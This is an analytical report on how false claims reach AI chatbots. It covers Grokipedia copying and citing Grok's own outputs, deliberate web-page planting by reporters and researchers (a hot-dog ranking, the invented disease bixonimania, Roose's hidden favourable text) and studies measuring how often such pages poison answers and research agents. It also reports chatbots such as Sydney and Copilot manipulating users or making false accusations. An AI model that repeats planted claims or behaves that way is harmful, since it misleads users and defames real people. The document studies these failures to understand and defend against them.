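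Even some of the Grokipedia articles without a notice contained passages copied from Wikipedia, though only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations led to Wikipedia or its sister sites. An entry on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's sentence beginning "Commissioned on 1996", including the grammatical mistake. A shared oddity like this could show that two sites had copied the story about Trask from each other. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) warned that language models were bringing a shift towards summaries "divorced or obfuscated from their provenance", and the power station entry is a small, harmless example.

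Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates about 880 frequently discussed websites as sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia. Sites that the editors consider generally reliable received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while sites they consider generally unreliable received 2.9% and 5.4%. Of the articles Grokipedia had rewritten, 11.7% cited at least one site that the list marks as blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. Using Wikipedia's own ratings favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for the Wikimedia group, though not on this study. But a separate set of reliability scores, which combines several expert ratings of news sites, gave much the same result. Most of the cited sites had no rating in either system.

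Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis concluded that it does, after finding 19 academic sites among the 100 that Grokipedia cites most, against two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared individual articles and found that academic work made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations in 69% of 1,000 heavily edited pairs. A later check on 200 core topics, using articles collected in September 2026, put the figure at 88%. The two results can both be true, because the studies covered different articles and a count of the top 100 sites leaves out thousands of less popular ones. Both studies found that Grokipedia cites proportionally less news, which may matter more for a biography.

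Triedman and Mantzarlis also had the impression that Grok gives more space to controversies about politicians, but they had read only a few such entries closely and said the pattern needed more study. For example, Grok's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a member of the US Congress, mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". The backlash did happen, so a reader could object that mentioning it there is slanted, but not that it is false.

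Their most relevant finding for laundering is that Grokipedia cites Grok. They counted 1,050 citations, or roughly one in 40,000, of users' conversations with the chatbot that had been shared on the social network X. One of them supports a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, and the effect of a 1999 food contamination scandal on public trust. The conversation begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer included a warning at the end that some of the dirt was solid and some speculative. Grokipedia's article used the claim without that warning.

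Triedman and Mantzarlis call this a possible case of "LLM auto-citogenesis", where LLM stands for large language model. The sentence about Verhofstadt is mild, and they do not say that it is false. But the loop is tighter than in the older cases, which needed a newspaper and an encyclopedia run by different people. Here a user's leading question produced the text, and a model from the same family treated it as a source. This is a good example of step 6, republication, followed by step 3, retrieval. Anyone who clicks on the citation can still see the user's request for dirt, so the origin of the text is not yet lost.

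A clearer falsehood appeared in the entry on Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies how information spreads online. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the original version claimed her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says the team did no such thing and traces the entry's source to the commentator Mike Benz. DiResta gives this as an example of hallucination, but it seems closer to laundering, because people had already made the accusation and the model repeated it in the neutral voice of an encyclopedia.

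Complaints of this kind have continued. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), a November article for Nieman Lab, starts with the entries about Adair, but also credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure corners of the internet. That ability could help or harm someone like Trask, because a search that finds a forgotten concert programme can also find an agent's post.

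### When other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia

In January 2026 the Guardian put just over a dozen questions to ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that the citations came up on obscure subjects, including the Basij (an Iranian paramilitary force) and the ownership of certain foundations, but not on widely covered ones such as HIV/AIDS or the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In one answer ChatGPT made stronger claims than Wikipedia does about the Iranian state's links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell.

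Some of the questions were about Sir Richard Evans, a British historian who testified as an expert witness against the Holocaust denier David Irving. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia and repeated already discredited claims about Evans. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* also mentions these questions. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* adds that material from Grokipedia was also appearing in answers from Anthropic's Claude.

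This is direct evidence of step 3 for false claims about a named, living person. One company's model wrote the page, and another company's model used it to answer a question. It is not evidence that ChatGPT was trained on the page, because ChatGPT was citing web pages it had apparently just looked up.

The source was also not completely hidden, because the citations named Grokipedia and readers could decide how much to trust it. It is unclear how many would. Evans has a long public career and can get a newspaper to report the mistake, but a less prominent person with a bad entry could do little more than fill in the suggestion form.

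Nine citations in a dozen or so questions is a high rate, but the Guardian picked the questions, so the figure doesn't measure ordinary use. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) quotes a broader estimate from March by Ahrefs, a company that analyses web traffic, of about 356,000 Grokipedia citations across AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. The Guardian's results suggest that the gap is probably smaller on obscure subjects.

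### What a ban on AI text can catch

DiResta and Robertson note that Wikipedia blocks AI submissions, "for better or worse". Such a ban is useful mainly because editors can reject an article they recognise as machine-written without having to disprove each sentence. A model can produce doubtful sentences much faster than volunteers can check them.

The ban depends on editors recognizing an agent's edits, though, which is hard when the edits are short. Nobody could tell from the words "and Joe Streater" whether a person or an agent had typed them. The ban also would not have kept out any of the older hoaxes, because people wrote them all. Those hoaxes broke Wikipedia's rule that claims need a source, which editors enforced quickly in the articles on Jarre and Guttenberg but not in the one on Streater.

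A ban on AI text also cannot do much about machine-made claims that first appear in a publication. If Shambaugh had not noticed the false quotations in Ars Technica, a volunteer could have typed one into an encyclopedia article by hand and cited Ars Technica, a news site with professional editors. That edit would have satisfied both the ban and the rule about sources. The ratings list helps against sites with bad reputations, but the Guardian and AP carried the false claims about Jarre and Streater.

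Haase describes another safeguard, which the German Wikipedia had introduced by 2009. It marks reviewed versions of an article so that readers can be more careful with recent changes. Haase warns that journalists still need to do their own research. The marks also don't help anyone who reads the claim in a newspaper or a chatbot's answer.

### Speed, scale and the missing history

People can spread a false claim quickly without AI. Someone added the extra name to Guttenberg's article on a Sunday evening, and it was on a front page on Monday. Correcting Streater's article took longest, and in principle a model could do that much better, since it can review a suggestion at any hour without waiting for an interested volunteer. In Grokipedia's first months, Grok typically reached a decision in about three minutes. It approved about three-quarters of all proposed factual changes, but xAI's own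 automated systems had proposed many of these, and the figure does not measure how many approvals were correct.

Grok then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions dated after late April 2026, with 13,002 suggestions waiting. To check whether Grok was still changing articles without showing it, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stoppage, and none of the texts had changed. xAI did not announce the stoppage. For months, people could submit corrections to false entries, but Grok did not review them. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had begun to recheck some articles and process suggestions again.

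A fault in one model can also affect far more people at once than a prankster could. The person at Goodwill put Streater's name into one article about a scandal. On 14 March 2026 Grok seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia, so a fault such as wrongly relying on a certain kind of source could have affected thousands of biographies. DiResta and Robertson do not report that a fault spread this way, and a mass rewrite could equally remove old errors.

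It did damage the record of earlier edits. Each suggestion was attached to a passage, and when the passage changed, the log relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of the ten accepted suggestions from launch week for the actress Prunella Scales's entry now appear as rejected, although their content seems to be in the article. A public feed of all edits had also disappeared by early March.

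Six years later, Koo could trace the accusation against Streater to a single day and a single network because Wikipedia had kept the edit. Anyone trying to trace a claim in Grokipedia this way would need copies made by others. The Internet Archive has some, and Triedman and Mantzarlis published their download of almost the entire launch version for other researchers to use.

That download is useful evidence, but it is also ready-made training data for any developer. It preserves the articles as they stood in October 2025, including their errors. If DiResta's entry contained the claim about her team and the 22 million tweets at launch, the download very probably still contains it, even if xAI has since corrected the entry.

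## Planted web pages that chatbots repeated

Nobody was trying to make ChatGPT repeat Grokipedia's claims about Richard Evans, so that case shows little about how much effort it takes to put a falsehood into a chatbot's answer. Two deliberate attempts succeeded with very little work. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page of lies about himself in February 2026. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led a team that invented a disease in 2024. Later experiments planted dozens of false claims at once, which gives a better idea of how often such attempts fail.

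### The hot-dog champion

Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, an expert in search engine optimisation, which means making web pages rank well in search results. She told him that a single post on a person's own website could change the answers AI tools gave everyone else, and that companies were already doing this to sell things. He said in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wanted a stupid example because it would attract attention. He decided against calling himself the best technology reporter because he thought that might be unethical.

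Germain wrote the page, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in 20 minutes and published it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It described competitive hot-dog eating as a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at a South Dakota championship that never took place. He ranked himself first, with seven and a half hot dogs. The others on the list were reporters he had made up and real ones who had given him permission.

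Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google used Germain's text almost word for word in its Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search page. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking. Gizmodo left open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page. Only a log of the pages Claude fetched could show which explanation is right.

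The chatbots must have retrieved Germain's page (step 3) rather than trained on it, because no company collects a corpus, trains a model on it and releases the model within a day. The page entered the context window of existing models, and nothing in the test suggests that it changed any model's weights. Gizmodo blurs this distinction when it describes companies scraping the web and feeding it "into the model without any vetting".

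A data void made the test easy. Gizmodo found that Google's chart of public interest in the topic was flat, meaning hardly anyone had searched for it, and presumably hardly anyone had written about it either. If Germain had claimed a Pulitzer Prize, his page would have had to compete with published lists of the real winners.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine. That wording dates from 15 May and clarified existing rules without adding new ones (PPC Land, 2026).

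### What happened once the hoax was news

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, read Germain's story and tried to take his title. She published an article about a later contest, in Paris as Germain remembers it, and ranked herself first. When she tested Google or ChatGPT (Germain could not recall which), the answer still named him as champion.

He thinks the main reason was that more pages mentioned his claim by then. These were his original post, his BBC article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI – and it only took 20 minutes*, and a few blog posts by other people. This is plausible, and it would mean that an article exposing the lie helped keep it in circulation. But the two attempts also differed in date and website, and the companies had been warned in the meantime, so one failure isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

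Similarly, in 2024 Google's AI Overviews advised people to put glue on pizza, based on an old Reddit joke. Fortune (2024) reports that the advice later reappeared, this time with a Business Insider article about the original mistake as its source.

In Germain's case, the coverage eventually improved the answers. When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview's answer was that no prominent ones were known for it. Further prompting produced a mention of a "misinformation case", but the answer attributed the discovery to "a recent study" instead of a reporter's stunt, and it linked to neither Germain's page nor his BBC article.

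ChatGPT first gave Gizmodo a hypothetical ranking of four famous technology journalists, with Kara Swisher at the top. It didn't mention Germain until Gizmodo asked more questions. It then said the story came from a single misleading or humorous source and linked to his page.

These repairs were narrow. Germain had written a second page, about imaginary traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. During the Scientific American interview, the host typed the topic into Google, and the AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops. Far fewer people had written about this hoax than about the first. A false claim about Odile Trask, the imaginary piano tuner, would likewise go uncorrected, because no newspaper would publish an article exposing it.

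### A disease with the joke printed on it

Thunström's team called its fake disease bixonimania. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann describes it as a skin condition that people supposedly got from staring at screens too long and rubbing their eyes. The team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before other experts have reviewed them.

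Anyone who read the papers through would have noticed they were fake. Mind Matters lists some of the warning signs. The lead author supposedly worked at "Asteria Horizon University" in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, from Star Trek, and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, from The Simpsons. The text included the sentence "this entire paper is made up". According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, another funder was the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

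Chatbots still presented the disease as real. Chris Stokel-Walker, who reported the experiment for Nature in April 2026, wrote that major AI systems began doing so within weeks of the upload. Gavi names ChatGPT and Gemini among them. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the episode as a sign of how vulnerable these systems are, even to very obvious falsehoods.

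Chatbots may have repeated the claim partly because it was obviously false only to someone who read the whole paper. A search tool often passes a model a short extract from each page, and an extract describing symptoms would leave out the mention of Starfleet Academy. The format probably also made the models more likely to accept the claim, since the systems in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* readily accepted material that looked like a research paper. A researcher quoted in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* also said that models make more errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it.

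The invention then spread into the medical literature when three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. This is a clear example of step 2, copying, and of laundering. Until the retraction, someone looking up bixonimania could find it in a peer-reviewed article with no jokes in it. Whether the case also includes step 6, republication, depends on how the researchers found the preprints. If a chatbot suggested them, a model's output entered the literature, but the researchers could equally have found them in an ordinary search.

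Journalists can be misled in a similar way. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finishing a story for ProPublica and suddenly fearing that he had missed something major. He had found a fictional website belonging to a real company and unreliable AI answers from Google. The phone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage business were also those of a Houston baklava caterer and a Dallas-area taxi service.

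### What bixonimania can show about training

An invented word makes a hoax easier to trace because a model can't have learned it from older text, though it could still guess at a meaning. Thunström chose the ending "-mania" because only psychiatry uses it, so a model that had never come across the hoax would probably guess that the word meant a mental disorder. If a chatbot is asked only "What is bixonimania?" and mentions sore eyes and too much screen time, the hoax has almost certainly reached it somehow.

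That still leaves open whether it arrived through retrieval or training. Answers within weeks of the upload were very probably retrieved, for the same reason as in Germain's test. An answer a year or two later could have come through either route, since developers may have trained newer models on text that includes the preprints. To prove step 5, learning, researchers would need to run the search-off test described earlier on a model with a training cut-off after the upload, and compare its answers with those about a second, unpublished disease.

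Inconsistent answers would not settle the matter either. If a chatbot calls the disease real one day and fake the next, it may have retrieved different pages, or the same weights may have produced both answers, since chatbots choose their words partly at random.

The word "bixonimania" can no longer provide a clean version of the test, because dozens of articles now explain that the disease is a hoax. A model trained on recent web text could learn about the disease and the debunking together. The preprints have already been taken down, but for the same reason, their removal can't show whether a model still depends on them.

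### The president and the rabies story

Members of a Reddit group have tried something similar as a protest, posting absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI companies will collect them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the group has 45,000 members and quotes a typical headline, in which American regulators rule that vanilla soy lattes are "legally three bean soup". OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) calls the group r/poisonai, while Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, calls it r/poison.

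In 2026 the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that both Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. The OECD's entry attributes this to the Reddit campaign and treats the case as data poisoning, which would mean that the falsehood came in through training. The summary's citations suggest that it came through retrieval instead. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the summary cited a false article from a source called WKNA49 and a real ABC News report on an unrelated subject. Neither is a Reddit post, so the claim must have passed through at least one more step between the Reddit group and the summary.

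The case shows that famous people are exposed too, because a data void can exist around a particular question even when much has been written about the person. Few people have had more written about them than Trump, but before the hoax there was probably almost nothing about Trump and rabies. Famous people do have the advantage that readers will recognise a claim like this as false.

### One planted page for each of 56 claims

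Stories like these can't give a success rate, because failed stunts usually don't make the news. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They made up 56 false claims and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on them. They then used AI to write a single page for each claim and published it. One page explained why all the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red, and another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term they had invented.

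Twenty-five days later, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim. They asked each question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and got 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source.

The biggest factor was where the page was published. Guerra and colleagues put some pages on a website more than six years old that Google indexed automatically, and these turned up in 56% of answers. Pages on new websites turned up in 29% of answers when the researchers submitted them to Google by hand, and in none when they left search engines to find them unaided.

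This result could help or hurt Trask, depending on where the agent posts its accusation. Chatbots may never find it on a brand-new blog that nobody links to. They are much more likely to find it on a long-established review site, and posting there takes the agent no extra effort. Copying can also raise the risk, because the trade directory that rewords the post may be far easier to find than the original.

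The 31% includes answers that warned the reader, for example by pointing out that no other source confirmed the claim. Of the answers that used or cited a planted page, 27% included such a warning. The share was 41% when the question was sceptical and 16% when it was neutral. Neither asking sceptically nor switching to a different chatbot reliably kept the page out of the answer.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a similar success rate from a different set-up. Researchers published posts on ten topics on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN and on YouTube, then questioned ten AI search platforms every day for a week. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one of the posts, and most of the topics that succeeded did so by the second day. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most widely, while DeepSeek never cited them. Southern (2026), apparently describing the same experiment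 in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four English-language tools picked up a made-up concept but most of the other topics failed.

Both studies found that planted pages worked about a third of the time, but this agreement is partly luck, because both rates depend on the websites and topics the researchers chose. If Guerra and colleagues had left out the pages that search engines had to find unaided, their rate would have been 42%. The audit of Kremlin disinformation described earlier found a much lower rate, but it counted only answers that endorsed a claim, not those that merely mentioned it, and mainstream outlets had already covered many of its topics.

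### How the systems choose what to believe

A page reaches the model only if it matches the question. Harold Triedman, who also worked on the Grokipedia comparison, told 404 Media that many AI systems use similarity to the question as a stand-in for accuracy. He said a snippet of 11 to 15 words could be particularly convincing if it closely resembled what the user had asked. Germain's title closely matched the question people then typed in.

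Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that when agents ran dozens of searches for a report, the searches kept returning the same few pages, including many that anyone can comment on or edit. Running more searches may therefore protect an agent less than expected, because one bad page can still be a large part of what it reads. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

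The researchers then tested the effect of a planted comment by altering search results before they reached the agent, without changing the real web. Adding as few as 13 words to one result got a made-up product or business into 38% to 51% of the reports. Those figures cover only the runs in which the search returned the altered result, so the chance of success on the live web would be lower.

In one example, they added a sentence to a Reddit result about food in Austin, telling readers to choose Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that does not exist. The agent's report described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page, making one anonymous sentence look like a general opinion. If the same thing happens with accusations, one false review of Trask could become a statement that local parents have concerns about her.

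Guerra and colleagues also compared thousands of ordinary web pages that ChatGPT had or had not retrieved for a set of difficult research questions. Correct technical terms and statistics near the top were each associated with roughly double the odds of retrieval. Clear provenance, such as a named author and a date, was associated with slightly lower odds. These are only correlations, and when the researchers included technical terms, statistics and similar features in most of their planted pages, they found no sign that it helped. An accusation therefore doesn't need to be skilfully written to reach a chatbot, and anonymity doesn't seem to make it less likely to do so.

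When retrieved pages disagree, the model has to favour one of them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that contradicted each other on one detail, such as the nationality of an invented person. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the attribution shifted the model's choice. The models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

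This order is sensible and would protect someone whom a newspaper had described accurately, but it would have made matters worse for Joe Streater, whom the Associated Press had wrongly named. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. The models were choosing between bare tables in a multiple-choice test, which is very different from reading web pages. Still, the two review sites that reworded the directory's accusation against Trask would supply this kind of repetition, while her concert programme and school newsletter don't mention the matter.

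### Whether an accusation would work as well

All these tests used claims that could hardly hurt anyone, and chatbots might be more careful when a claim could ruin somebody. Germain's page flattered him, and the colleagues he named had agreed to appear. Futurism soon raised the possibility of libel, asking what would happen if someone tricked an AI into spreading harmful lies about another person.

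Two findings support the sceptic. Guerra and colleagues found that their planted pages were least effective when the question itself contained a conspiracy theory, such as "Why are governments using 5G towers to push people to rural areas?" They suggest that loaded wording may trigger safeguards, but they didn't test this, and those claims were also among the least believable. A story about a piano tuner who kept parents' deposits is easy to believe. A parent would also be more likely to ask whether Trask is any good than about a theft, and in this experiment neutral questions drew the fewest warnings.

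*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report by the developers of a family of open models, describes attempts to make their model produce damaging falsehoods about private people, including lawsuits that never happened. The model refused in the vast majority of cases, though results varied a good deal with the language and the person's name. But these attempts tested whether the model would invent an accusation. A model that refuses to do that may still summarise an accusation it finds on a web page, because the accusation then appears to have a source.

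Other cases suggest that the seriousness of a false claim does little to stop a chatbot from making it. Bixonimania was a medical claim, and one would expect chatbots to take extra care with health. Futurism reports that in November 2025 a Google model falsely stated that someone had accused Senator Marsha Blackburn of rape. Earlier that year, a solar company in Minnesota sued Google because AI Overviews had falsely reported that regulators were investigating it, with citations that did not support the story. Futurism treats both as hallucinations, so they are not evidence about planted pages, but they show that Google's safeguards let grave accusations through. ChatGPT's answers about Evans are more similar to the planted-page cases, because the model repeated discredited claims about a living person from a page it cited.

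The objection has some force for loaded questions and for famous people, about whom a chatbot can find plenty of other material. It is much weaker for ordinary questions about private people. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of this, and the obvious reason is ethical. Guerra and colleagues excluded real people and anything defamatory, and took their pages down afterward.

A safer experiment would use invented people, since a chatbot can't easily distinguish them from obscure real ones. Researchers could make up fifty tradespeople, with ordinary names that no real person in the trade shares, and give each a few harmless pages like Trask's. They could then publish a mild complaint about half of them and an accusation of theft about the rest, on the same websites, and ask the chatbots whether each one was worth hiring.

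## Two cases where text from the web seems to have entered model weights

Germain's hot-dog page changed chatbots' answers within a day, which is too fast for training to explain. Training is a much more plausible explanation in two older cases. Models from several companies gave hostile descriptions of Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology reporter, long after he had written about a disturbing Microsoft chatbot. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic complete scientific sentences with the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". The evidence about the phrase is far stronger than the evidence about Roose.

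### Hostile answers about Kevin Roose

In February 2023 Roose wrote about his two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The article went viral, and Microsoft soon restricted what the chatbot could do.

For months afterwards, readers sent Roose screenshots of answers from other chatbots that seemed oddly hostile towards him. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) repeats two examples from an article he published in August 2024. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". A version of Meta's Llama 3 accused him of making Sydney "feel special and unique" and then manipulating it. That answer ran several paragraphs and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

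Roose's explanation was that AI companies had scraped the many stories about Sydney and trained other models on them. In a passage that Longreads quoted, he wrote that these systems learned to associate his name with "the demise of a prominent chatbot" and "saw me as a threat". He had discussed the theory with AI researchers, some of whom had worked on Bing. Llama 3 seems to support the theory, because it has no connection with Bing and Meta released it more than a year after Sydney.

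A model could learn to put Roose's name next to disapproving words without seeing him as a threat or having any other view of him. *Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests another explanation. It reports that AI assistants pick up traits from characters in their training stories who resemble them. An assistant trained on hundreds of articles about Sydney might therefore write about Roose as Sydney would have, although the characters in that study were human.

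Roose then tried to change the answers. Experts advised him to place favourable information on sites that chatbots often use as sources, and he added text to his own website that chatbots could read but human visitors could not see. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, chatbots began praising him within days and left out the negative coverage unless asked about it. Roose said he couldn't rule out a coincidence, but ChatGPT also repeated a joke he had hidden in the text, that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. It noted that the claim was humorous and untrue.

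The joke is good evidence that ChatGPT had retrieved his page (step 3). It does little to show where the earlier hostility came from, because a flattering page in the context window can outweigh what a model learned in training.

### Other explanations for the hostility

Retrieval could explain some of the hostile answers too. A chatbot that searched for Roose's name would have found the Sydney coverage immediately, and Gemini's mild remark about sensationalism could easily be a summary of it. Sydney itself could search the web, and it accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s after the agency had reported on Sydney's behaviour, according to the *Sydney (Microsoft)* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Microsoft's Copilot accused Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, of crimes he had spent years covering. So a chatbot can turn accurate articles into a false accusation because a reporter's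 name appears beside the crime. But retrieval can't explain Llama 3's answer if the user's copy had no search tool.

Llama 3 was asked, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" The question assumes that the model has feelings about him, and "these days" suggests that they have a history. An essay in the AI Incident Database compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever premise they are given and build on it. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes an extreme case from 2024, when a prompt led Copilot to call itself SupremacyAGI and order users to kneel.

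A leading question can explain the tone of Llama 3's answer but not its content. The question doesn't mention Sydney, so the model must have gotten that reference from another source.

Web developer Baldur Bjarnason offers the simpler explanation that people dislike Roose and the models repeat what they say. His *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end* asserts that "I hate that guy" is the internet's most common response to Roose's name. Krueger and Osler disagree, saying that as far as they know nobody had been accusing Roose of sensationalism or of manipulating Sydney, but neither they nor Bjarnason counted what people had written about him.

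Both probably go too far. Improve the News' *Microsoft AI Chatbot Testers Report Problematic Responses*, a summary of reactions in 2023, includes the view that such conversations unsettle only people who don't understand how AI works, which is close to a charge of sensationalism. A writer at Defector was much harsher about Roose, but that was over his coverage of an OpenAI demonstration in 2024, too late for Llama 3 to have learned from it. Even if no person had made the accusation, a model could have come up with the word "manipulate" by itself from many descriptions of a reporter pressing a chatbot about its dark side.

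Chance also matters. People rarely send reporters screenshots of bland answers, so Roose's collection could be a few dozen odd replies out of many thousands. Bjarnason quotes a later answer that begins "I love Kevin Roose!", which suggests that a single reply is a poor guide to what a model usually writes.

Llama 3 probably learned about the Sydney episode in training, since so many sites covered it, and a loaded question then probably led it to use that knowledge in a rant. There is no proof that training also made the model more hostile to Roose than to other reporters.

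A controlled test would compare two models whose training text differs only in whether it includes the Sydney coverage. Researchers would ask each model neutral questions about Roose hundreds of times with search off, and the answers would be rated for hostility by people who didn't know which model produced them. They would also need to ask about other technology reporters, in case the answers are hostile to all of them. A cheaper version could compare open-weight models with training cut-offs before and after February 2023, but these would differ in many other ways. Krueger and Osler rely heavily on Roose's explanation and report no test of either kind.

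### Whether a chatbot can gossip

Krueger and Osler, philosophers at the University of Exeter, use the case to argue that chatbots gossip. By their definition, gossip needs a speaker, a hearer and an absent person they discuss. The information must also be "juicy", meaning it is not common knowledge and involves judging the person against some norm, usually unfavourably. Gossip also feels intimate, as if the speaker had chosen it for the hearer. "Odile Trask tunes pianos" would not count, but "I hear a school got rid of her over some deposits" would.

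Krueger and Osler distinguish two main kinds of gossip. In bot-to-user gossip, a chatbot gives a person an unflattering and unsupported judgement of somebody else, as Gemini did when asked about Roose. In bot-to-bot gossip, such judgements pass unnoticed from one system into another's training data. They call this second kind "feral" because nothing keeps it plausible. A person who tells a wildly unlikely story about a colleague risks losing the listener's trust, and so has a reason to hold back. No such check applies when one model's output becomes another's training text, so the story can grow more extreme as it spreads.

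The harms they name are damage to reputation, blacklisting by employers or landlords, shame and stigma, and the distress these cause. They call these harms "technosocial" because they begin online and affect a person's life offline. Roose learned of his problem only because readers told him, and someone who loses a job or a flat because of a chatbot's answer may never learn why.

One objection is that gossip requires motives, and a language model has none. Krueger and Osler agree that chatbots are not conscious and get no pleasure from passing on a story, but they argue that the three-way structure and the juicy content are still present, and that companies design chatbots to seem intimate by giving them friendly default tones, voices and memories of earlier chats. They accept that the point about intimacy fails when both parties are machines, and claim only a partial resemblance to gossip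 in that case. They prefer "gossip" to "slander" or "bad-mouthing" because the boundaries are blurry even among humans, and because the word helps people recognise a distinct kind of harm.

This reply is good enough for bot-to-user gossip. Trask would lose the same customers whether or not the chatbot had a motive.

The claim that chatbots gossip with one another depends partly on how gossip is defined, but it is also a factual claim, and Krueger and Osler's paper supports it only weakly. In Roose's own theory, later models learned from articles written mostly by people. For one chatbot's hostility to have reached another, somebody would have had to publish a hostile answer (step 6) and a developer would have had to train on it (steps 4 and 5). Krueger and Osler don't show that either happened. They infer the transmission from the apparent lack of human critics, and they give no example of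 a claim that became more extreme as it moved between models. Some of their other cases, such as ChatGPT's false report that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, look like ordinary hallucinations.

They also predict a third kind, in which users feed gossip to chatbots so that the chatbots will spread it. The University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* repeats the warning. This prediction has held up better, since Germain did much the same thing with his hot-dog page a few months later, though mainly to make himself look good.

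### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way of making detailed images of very small things, but there is no such technique as "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the phrase to two unrelated mistakes. Software used to digitise two 1950s papers from the journal Bacteriological Reviews joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Iranian papers published in 2017 and 2019 then used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, probably because of a translation error, as the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

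Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers and seeing how they continued the text. BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, did not produce the phrase. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced it, and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still did years later. In one run with a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase.

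GPT-3 could not search the web and was very unlikely to invent this particular nonsense phrase, so the result is strong evidence of step 5. However, it shows only that the models could continue a familiar passage, which is much easier than answering a question from scratch. The experiments with invented biographies found a large gap between these two abilities, so a student who asks GPT-4o how to photograph bacteria may never see the phrase.

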